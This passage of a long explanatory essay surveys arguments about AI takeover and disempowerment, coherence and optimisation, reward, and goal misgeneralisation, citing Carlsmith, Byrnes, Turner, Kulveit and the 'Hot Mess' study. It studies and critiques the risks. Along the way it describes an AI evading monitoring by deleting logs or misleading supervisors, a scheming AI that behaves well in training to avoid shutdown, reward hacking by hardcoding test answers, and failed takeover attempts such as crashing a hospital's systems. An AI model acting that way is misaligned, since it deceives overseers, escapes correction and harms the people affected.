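These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could move quickly from hacking to physical control, but they are weaker against a slower plan. Steckler quotes Ajeya Cotra, who describes rogue agents that first gain control of an AI company and its future systems, at a time when governments and armies may depend completely on those systems. Steckler answers that armed forces are unlikely to become so dependent and that the change would take a long time. His strongest evidence concerns present-day equipment, so his conclusion is less secure for later decades. It also doesn't cover AIs that gain influence without fighting.

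### Six probabilities and the word "inevitably"

Carlsmith assigned these probabilities to his six premises in April 2021, when he estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, so they are not a current forecast.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps are true | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
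| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe systems than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he did not publish new figures for each step in the report. He had warned in 2021 against taking the numbers too seriously. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

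Multiplying six probabilities can also mislead. People may fail to properly imagine a world where the earlier steps have come true, or they may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the total. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three steps, and again got about 5 per cent. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

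The first two steps were mainly predictions about technology and demand. If we assume both are true and keep Carlsmith's other 2021 figures, the probability rises to about 10 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can make such systems safe, whether they would deploy unsafe ones, and whether people could contain the damage. Carlsmith noted that $1 trillion was roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing control. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, but wasn't confident that they would respond well enough.

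Even for someone who rejects these figures, "inevitably" is hard to defend because it requires near-certainty at every step. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung makes one of the strongest claims of this kind, arguing that because disempowering humanity is useful for many misaligned goals, a misaligned AI that can do it will try. That step goes straight from Goal Realization to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It is most convincing for an AI with open-ended goals, an easy route to takeover and no values that count against the result. But it fails for a misaligned AI that can get nearly everything it wants by cooperating and is unsure a takeover would succeed. People may also decide not to build the most dangerous kind of system, or may succeed in giving it values that prevent an attempt.

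### Attempts that could never succeed

Most of these arguments assume that an AI would attempt a takeover only if doing so made sense. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith assumed that an AI would see at least some realistic chance of success and be fairly good at judging that chance, though he acknowledged that these assumptions could be relaxed.

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, considers what happens without them. He argues that an AI's tendency to seek power could come from a persona it adopts or from reinforcement learning, rather than from working out that power would be useful. The AI might also be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but unable to judge whether a particular break-in would help with a larger plan. It could then carry out dangerous actions skilfully as part of a plan with no plausible chance of success.

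Suppose the AI in the earlier example believes it has a 70 per cent chance of taking over when its real chance is close to zero. It will go ahead, because it needs only 60 per cent. Making takeover even harder will not deter it unless it notices the change. An AI drawn to power for its own sake, or playing the part of a rebellious machine, may not compare the odds at all.

A failed takeover attempt would not disempower humanity, but it could still do great damage. If a model shut down a hospital's computers as the first step in a hopeless plan, it would harm patients even though the plan failed. Taylor therefore expects a period of danger that begins before AIs are capable enough for a takeover attempt to be rational. He recommends more emphasis on option control, which can block a harmful action even when the AI has misjudged its chances. It might also help to prepare for more capable systems.

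His argument weakens the claim that only a competent optimiser could be dangerous. It depends on AIs being capable enough to cause serious harm but poor at judging their own plans. The AI agents that hacked into companies in 2026 make it easier to believe that AIs could be that capable, though a break-in does not by itself show that an agent was seeking power.

### Losing influence without a takeover

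An AI can gain power without people losing control. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) treats AI empowerment and human disempowerment as separate ideas and asks what must be true for the first to lead to the second. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid has a lot of power, but people have lost little control if they can easily replace it. If they depend on the AI and no longer know how to run the grid themselves, they have lost much more, even if the AI never sought anything beyond its assigned task.

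*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could lead humanity to lose control permanently, even without any coordinated power-seeking. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work may matter more.

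For over a century, about 60 per cent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because they earn money doing work that others need. Governments have relied on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even culture has depended on people, since a belief that destroyed the community holding it usually disappeared too.

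AI could weaken all these ties if it came to do nearly every kind of work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that did not. People would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to take over, so society might come to depend on AI even before AI could do every job. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens satisfied.

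Kulveit and colleagues argue that laws to protect people's position would become harder to pass, because companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also argue that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The process could end in two ways. In "relative disempowerment", people might live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people might struggle to get food or energy because AI-run businesses could pay more for land and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals.

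A gradual, comfortable loss of control is harder to classify than a violent takeover. Carlsmith's concern about disempowerment excluded cases where people deliberately and freely hand over authority. But people might freely agree to each small step, such as letting an AI choose a supplier or manage a budget, without ever choosing to give up control.

None of the AIs in this story needs the wrong final goal, and each might do exactly what its owner asks. That is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The pressure comes from competition between companies and between states. AI would make that competition more effective at producing whatever it already rewards, including things that harm people. The effect is similar to that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which sacrificed whatever its proxy left out, except that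 here no single agent has to pursue the proxy as its goal.

The argument is weakest where it claims that human participation is the only reason societies have served people reliably. Many countries support retired people, which suggests that laws, family ties and moral beliefs matter as well as economic need. But retired people can vote and often have working relatives, so the example does not show that support would survive if almost nobody worked. People who own shares in AI companies might also keep an income without working, but this would protect few people unless ownership was widespread.

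*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Recessions, wars or new laws could slow a process that takes decades. Severe economic damage from AI might also cut off the investment that further AI progress required. Kulveit and colleagues make a serious case that disempowerment could happen without a takeover, but these possible interruptions make it hard to call that outcome inevitable.

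## Whether capable AI systems become single-minded optimisers

Premise 1 of the argument for disempowerment is that a capable AI will optimise some goal. The theorems on power-seeking assume this, as does any calculation of when an AI would think a takeover worth attempting. People can build optimisers, such as the chess engine Stockfish, but there is disagreement about whether AI systems tend to become optimisers of events in the wider world as they get more capable, even when nobody designs them to.

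### A money pump

Coherence arguments from decision theory are one reason to expect capable AI systems to become single-minded optimisers. An agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off after a series of trades, even though it welcomes each one. A capable agent would avoid such losses, so it should come to act as if it were maximising a utility function.

Suppose an agent prefers a stapler to a clock, a lamp to a stapler, and a clock to a lamp. It will pay one cent to trade an item for one it prefers, and it starts with a clock and a dollar. A trader gives it a stapler for the clock and a cent, then a lamp for the stapler and a cent, then the original clock for the lamp and a cent. The agent now has its clock and 97 cents. After 33 such rounds, it has the clock and one cent.

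No utility function fits an agent that prefers a stapler to a clock, a lamp to the stapler, and the clock to the lamp. Each preferred item would need a higher number, so the clock would need a higher number than itself. The agent can stop its losses from trading around this cycle by ranking the three goods in any order.

A ranking is enough for choices between certain results. For gambles, the standard result is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

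- The agent can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of something else.

Any such agent chooses as if it had a utility function and always took the gamble with the highest expected utility.

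Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes how people extend coherence arguments to superintelligence. They argue that if we could spot an inconsistency in a superintelligent agent, the agent could spot it too, so powerful agents should at least look consistent to us.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah himself thinks coherence does not make an agent pursue goals, because any agent, however aimless, perfectly maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the exact history of the world that occurs while the agent acts, and 0 to every other history.

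This also applies to the agent with the clock. If it enjoys trading for its own sake, it made no mistake by paying 99 cents for 99 trades. The trades are a mistake only if it cares about what it ends up owning, which is an extra assumption that isn't part of the theorem.

The utility function in Shah's example is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down until the agent has finished acting. A short description such as "it wants lamps" is much better, if true, because it lets us predict what the agent will do next. But we have to watch the agent or look inside it to find out whether such a description fits.

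*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts) accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that coherence still pushes agents towards it. An agent that cares about lamps and clocks loses money by trading in circles, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Training can apply similar pressure. If developers score an agent on what it owns at the end of the day, trading in circles earns a low score, and training will tend to remove the habit. In that case, the agent comes to care about outcomes because of what the developers chose to score.

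This pressure may be weak. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith points out that it depends on how much an agent loses by being inconsistent. He thinks a person who wants to be more successful would often do better to go to the gym or take a public speaking class than to make her preferences perfectly consistent. He also notes that the theorems don't mention time. Suppose someone refuses to lie today, even though this will lead her to tell five lies later. She is doing badly if she aims to minimise lies, but she may instead care each day about not lying that day. Her preferences are then consistent at each moment, although no single goal explains what she does over the week.

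### Work that takes years

MIRI expects goal-oriented behaviour from a superintelligence for the more practical reason that difficult long-term work requires a system to keep pursuing an outcome. If an AI spent five years developing a vaccine, for example, a cell line might die, a supplier might go bankrupt, and a regulator might ask for another trial. Nobody could write instructions in advance for every setback, so the AI would have to keep noticing how far it was from a working vaccine and finding another way to get there.

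This is a good argument that any AI able to do such work will pursue an outcome persistently while doing it, but a weaker argument that the AI will have an outcome of its own that it pursues all the time. Carlsmith agrees that companies will want some AIs to work towards results years away, and considers this the most serious reason to expect AIs with long-term goals. But he sees no strong commercial demand for an AI that tries to optimise all future galaxies. Customers want AIs that follow instructions safely, including instructions to work on a long project. Such a system would pursue a long-term outcome only when somebody told it to, and different copies would often receive different instructions.

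He compares this with a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives. She is trying to bring about an outcome, but she does so because virtue requires it. Similarly, an AI might check whether each possible action follows its instructions, rather than try to maximise how much instruction-following it does over time. Such an AI would shut down if its operators told it to, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards.

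### How exact the motives have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give a superintelligence strange drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that AI motives may well be strange, and that if an AI optimised hard enough for slightly wrong long-term values, the resulting world could be nearly worthless to us. But he argues that developers need an AI that reliably rejects dangerous actions, not one whose goals are safe to optimise without limit, and he thinks this leaves more room for error.

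He compares recognising photographs of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier's criteria for a cat may differ slightly from a human's and still label almost every photograph correctly. Small errors matter much more if a system searches for the image that best fits those criteria, because the search will favour images that the criteria wrongly rate as cat-like.

Carlsmith then imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the difference shows up in a situation where dishonesty would be dangerous. People's ideas of honesty also differ in odd hypothetical cases, and we still trust some people in situations we have never seen them face.

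He does not think this makes safety easy. An AI working hard towards an outcome will push against any rule that gets in its way. It will break a rule that has too little weight when enough is at stake, but if the rule has too much weight, the AI may become so cautious about breaking it that it is no longer useful. A rule can also stop working when the AI changes how it understands the world. For example, a definition of lying based on Newton's physics might fail for an AI that thinks in terms of quantum mechanics.

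Carlsmith hopes that good behaviour will carry over to dangerous situations, partly because current models follow instructions well in unfamiliar ones. That is real evidence, but it comes mostly from systems that could not have taken over. For this part of his argument, he sets aside the case of an AI that behaves well only to mislead its developers. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

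### Imitation or search

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) starts by asking how an AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences would find the right actions, since random ones would almost never work. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

The first is consequentialism, meaning that the AI searches for actions that will bring about the outcomes it wants. Byrnes says that programs built this way are ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it. An instruction such as "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying", because avoiding detection satisfies the objective just as well. He doesn't object to ruthless programs that play chess or design chips. Evolution made people less ruthless by giving them social instincts, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do the same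 for AI.

The second explanation is imitation. A language model learns to predict what people write, and can then write similar text. Byrnes believes today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from this, so he doesn't expect them to be ruthless by default. But he argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. So he thinks either language models will never reach superintelligence and a different kind of AI will, or somebody will modify them to search for outcomes. He expects the first, but thinks both lead to a ruthless superintelligence.

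To explain the limit on imitation, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented science without outside help, but he thinks current language models could not do the same. They would need to keep changing their parameters as they learned, and they would need some test of which new ideas to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. A test that worked would amount to an objective, and after enough centuries it would influence them far more than the human text they started with.

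In reply to a reader, Byrnes says he thinks people who forgot everything after an hour could not invent things, even if they kept careful notes. He imagines a line of people from a century before linear algebra existed, each with an hour to work and pass on notes. He thinks nobody could absorb the earlier ideas well enough in an hour to add to them, however good the notes were.

Other readers questioned whether search must lead to ruthlessness, since most people are not ruthless even though they pursue outcomes well enough to have invented science. An AI that learned human-like motives from text might likewise keep them while it learned to pursue outcomes. One reader suggested that developers could give a model a good character and keep training that character as the model learned. Byrnes asked where the training data for this learning would come from. The reader answered that a model might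 use its existing values to decide what to learn from experience, as people do. The reader added that people also learn from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome.

These objections show that both explanations can be partly true of the same system. Byrnes may still be right that the system would rely more on search as it moved further beyond human knowledge. His case is strongest for an AI that learns by itself for a very long time, and weaker for one that people keep training and correcting.

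### What a reward leaves behind

Byrnes's view that search leads to ruthlessness draws on experience with reinforcement learning, where programmers write an objective and the algorithm finds whatever scores well. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained this way usually does not have a high score as its goal.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so training does not strengthen an interest in it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

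Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, whether they seek the reward itself or something that always comes with it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward.

In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerned "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it plan with a learned model of the world. The AI that worries Byrnes most would plan with such a model, so the essay is a weaker objection to his argument. The writer gwern, whose objection appears in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

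In a later essay, Turner argues that reward hacking by language models usually consists of finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a software test directly into the program. A model can learn to do that without caring about reward for its own sake, so reward hacking is weaker evidence against Turner's view than it appears.

Even if Turner is right, training could still produce optimisers. The robot in his essay has the goal of getting rubbish into the bin and protects that goal from change, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. The essay mainly shows that we can't infer an agent's goal from its reward.

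### What a new proof would show

One way to test Byrnes's proposed limit on language models is to see whether one can prove a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades.

Such a proof would be evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already worked out. The evidence would be even stronger if most experts had expected the opposite result, because a model that only predicted what experts would say would have got it wrong.

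The proof would be much less informative about whether the ability came from imitation or search. Developers train their leading models on human text and then use reinforcement learning, so both could contribute. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning is not imitation, but he thinks it adds little to what models can do. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so studies of earlier models may soon be out of date. A model might also learn mathematicians' methods from text and then apply them to an unsolved problem. Mathematics suits search unusually well because a computer can check proofs. If the model found its proof mainly by search, that would support Byrnes's view of where such abilities come from, but weaken his expectation that language models will not acquire them.

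The proof also would not show that search makes a model ruthless. A system can search single-mindedly within one problem and do nothing outside it, as Stockfish does in chess.

The test Byrnes proposed is also harder than proving a theorem, where people have already posed the famous questions and developed their fields. The models in his sealed world would have to invent new fields themselves and then build on them for centuries.

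A new proof could therefore undermine the strong version of Byrnes's premise, that language models cannot get well beyond human knowledge, but it would not settle his narrower claim that they could not keep inventing new fields without people.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to look for single-mindedness is to study how models fail. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears about paperclip maximisers assume a "supercoherent" AI that narrowly pursues one wrong goal. People are intelligent but are a "hot mess" of changing and conflicting aims, and highly capable AI might fail in the same way.

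*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by giving a model the same task many times. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If it makes different mistakes, or errs only some of the time, part of its error is inconsistent, which they call variance. The total error is the bias squared plus the variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if all the error is consistent and 1 if all of it is inconsistent.

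On coding tasks, a program either passes or fails each test. If a model's programs pass a test in a fraction p of attempts, the total error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). For a single test, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate, p.

| Pass rate | Total error | Consistent part | Inconsistent part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
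| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

A model that rarely fails can therefore have a high value. For a set of tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so the result also depends on how the failures are spread.

They studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to AI safety. In most experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

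Their most robust finding was that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much less consistent in attempts longer than the model's median than in shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 changed its answer in almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

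The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models did not make less consistent errors on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably.

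Combining several answers made the errors more consistent. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that their tasks had clear right answers and that they saw no serious flaw in what training had rewarded. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models will get better at pursuing it, and the consistent error from that bad objective will come to dominate.

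### Whether a messy agent can have a goal

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this measure of incoherence has little to do with whether a system has a goal. A very capable model might have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would come from inconsistency, but it would almost never make an error. A rock is perfectly consistent even though it has no goal. RobertM also argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than the wrong aim.

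The objection is right that the measure cannot show whether an AI has a stable goal. Suppose an AI wants to avoid monitoring, and in each attempt it chooses at random between deleting a log, misleading a supervisor and waiting for a better chance. Researchers who compared only its actions might call it a hot mess, even though it has the same goal every time.

One of the study's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

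*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main finding. A long chain of reasoning may support more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that many of the inconsistent errors happen because a model loses track of information it read earlier. Researchers could test this by repeating the information just before the model decides. If that corrected the error, the problem would be memory rather than the lack of a goal.

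The study also drew on a survey Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 AI models, living things, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings were subjective and came from very few people. Even if they were right, they would not be very reassuring, because people are less single-minded than many simpler animals but much better at reshaping the world.

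### Longer tasks

A reader of RobertM's critique asked how models could be getting less coherent when AI companies are competing to have them work on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

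Work like this requires models either to make very few mistakes or to correct them. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruined the task, a model would complete a task of 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Success at longer tasks is therefore good evidence that models are getting better at keeping to an aim and recovering from setbacks, as we would expect from MIRI's argument.

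This is compatible with the results of Hägele and colleagues, who studied how a model's errors are divided, whereas METR measures how often a model succeeds. A model that goes from passing a test 50 per cent of the time to 90 per cent has become more reliable, but its error-incoherence on that test has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

But an AI that works persistently on one task need not pursue a single goal across all its tasks. One copy of a model might spend hours repairing a web browser while another spends hours fixing an accounting program, each working towards the aim it was given. For premise 1 to lead to disempowerment, an AI would also need to have a lasting aim of its own, or to keep pursuing an assigned task even when its operators told it to stop.

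## How training can produce a goal nobody intended

Developers shape a neural network's aims indirectly. They choose a reward, or examples for the network to copy, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until it scores well. Several aims can lead to the same score, so even if developers reward exactly what they want, the network can learn an aim they did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

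Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any system that learns. A system has misgeneralised its goal if, in a setting it did not meet in training:

- it is able to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour does not fit that goal;
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

"Able" means that a small adjustment, such as a different prompt or a little extra training, would make the system do the intended task well. "Goal" describes the system's behaviour, so the system need not represent the goal internally. This definition could be empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by counting something as a goal only if it helps us predict what the system will do.

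### Several goals with the same score

Shah and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an assistant that learns to book Alice's flights from two of her past choices. It looks for weights on cost, stops and night flights that would explain those choices. Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant learns +1, −5 and +2. The table shows one of Alice's past choices and then an invented new choice between two non-stop flights.

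| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights correctly pick the flight Alice took in the past, which was the only one without a stop. In the new choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which Alice would hate. Its training examples were accurate, but they didn't show that she prefers cheap daytime flights.

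When several goals fit the training data, which one the system learns depends on its inductive biases (built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others) and partly on chance. Koch and colleagues expect a system to learn a stand-in for the intended goal more readily if the stand-in is simpler, easier to predict, or achieved more often.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that a small initial preference can grow during training. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a score. The higher a policy's score, the more likely the model is to follow that policy. Training changes the score at the rate w × (r − J), where w is the probability of following the policy, r is the policy's average reward and J is the mixture's average reward.

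Suppose policies A and B both earn a reward of 1, policy C earns 0, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected reward, J, is 0.8. A's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and B's at 0.06, while C's falls at 0.16. C's probability shrinks towards zero, as the developers would want, but A's lead over B also grows, even though both earn the same reward. If A and B behave differently in some new setting, A's higher initial probability will largely determine what the model does there. This example is simplified, because real training also changes the policies themselves.

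### A wrong goal, a wrong reward or a lost skill

Reward misspecification can produce behaviour that looks much like goal misgeneralisation. One way to tell them apart is to score the agent's behaviour in the new situation using the training reward. The agent that put a bucket over its head still scores well, because its designers penalised only the dry tomatoes it could see, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. Many researchers call a gap between what designers want and what they reward "outer misalignment", and a gap between what they reward and what the system pursues "inner misalignment".

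When a real product misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether training rewarded the behaviour or the model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it saw few harmful questions in training and so learned to give informative answers to everything. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues consider the case unresolved.

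Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of skill, in which the system stops doing anything competent. Koch and colleagues argue that incompetence can cause only accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can do any amount of harm and becomes more dangerous as it improves. Accidents can be terrible too, but better training in the relevant skill should make them rarer. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that such training may instead increase the harm from a planner with the wrong goal, because getting better at predicting what its actions will do makes it better at achieving that goal.

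### Running past the coin

Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally, though they adopted the term only in a later version of their paper, which other researchers cite under Langosco's name. Their first example is the CoinRun agent mentioned earlier. They trained it on 100,000 levels, where it had to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the hazards, so it had not lost its skills.

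In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but these successes seem to have been mostly luck, because a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

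Koch and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agent ran past it. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels cut this failure to about a third, according to one reader's estimate from their chart. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level could learn to reach coins anywhere in a level.

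Armstrong and colleagues tried another remedy, which was to have the agent generate more than one possible goal. After observing 50 new levels without receiving any reward, their agent produced two candidates, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. It got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels when it pursued both goals, and in 71.70 per cent when a person specified the correct one. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is harder for other researchers to check. The method also requires the agent to observe new situations before it has to act in them.

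Koch and colleagues also examined two parts of their CoinRun agent's network, one that chose actions and one that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimate was much higher near the end wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. So the part that estimated reward had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right. This supports the view that training does not produce clean optimisers, since even a very simple agent with a single reward didn't acquire one consistent goal.

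### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues give an example from research that wasn't designed to show the problem. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. The agent gained reward for a correct visit and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the right order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

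In the test, the researchers replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though it could see its reward falling, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could still move around, whereas it got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down instead. An agent that cared about reward and understood what was happening would have stopped following, so this result fits Turner's argument that training on a reward need not make an agent want that reward.

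The agent that cut down trees shows that correct feedback can arrive too late. It kept learning throughout, and at first, cutting down more trees earned it more reward. Once it was good at this, it destroyed nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where the trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered.

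### Learned optimisers and the comparison with evolution

In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed a theory of learned optimisers, also called mesa-optimisers. Training is a form of optimisation because it searches for network settings that score well. For some tasks, the simplest network that scores well may itself search for good actions. A network that plays chess well may have to judge possible moves by where they lead. Such a network has some internal standard for judging moves, and training might produce one that agrees with the reward only in familiar situations.

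Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case, the kind of scheming AI discussed earlier. It would behave perfectly throughout training to avoid being shut down, so it would score the same as an AI with the intended goal. More varied training might not expose it, because it would try to behave well in every test it recognised.

Goal misgeneralisation does not require a learned optimiser. The CoinRun agent may have learned only a habit of moving right, and Koch and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimisation. A learned optimiser with the right goal can still be dangerous if it pursues that goal by unacceptable means. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that some networks plan internally, but they consider it an open question to what extent existing systems do this. They expect internal planning to become much more common because it is often an efficient way to solve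 long tasks.

Natural selection is the usual example of an optimisation process that produced agents with goals different from what it optimised for, and MIRI also compares it with training. Koch and colleagues include friendship and love among the things people want because they once helped our ancestors leave descendants. They also note that our appetite for rich food now often leads to obesity.

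Human evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce agents that want another, but it is weak evidence of how often AI training will do so. Natural selection acts on genes, which only roughly determine how a brain develops, whereas training adjusts the connections in a network directly. Developers can also test a model in unusual situations and then retrain it, whereas nobody tested whether human desires would still work well in a world with supermarkets. Human evolution is also a single case, and it gave most people a mixture of desires that restrain one another, not an obsession with one thing.

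Ngo and colleagues use the comparison differently, to explain how a goal can become more ambitious. People evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers. An AI might likewise extend a goal it learned on small tasks to much larger ones. Generalising beyond the training data can also be helpful. InstructGPT's developers trained it to follow instructions in English, and it also learned to follow them in French.

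### When a means becomes an end

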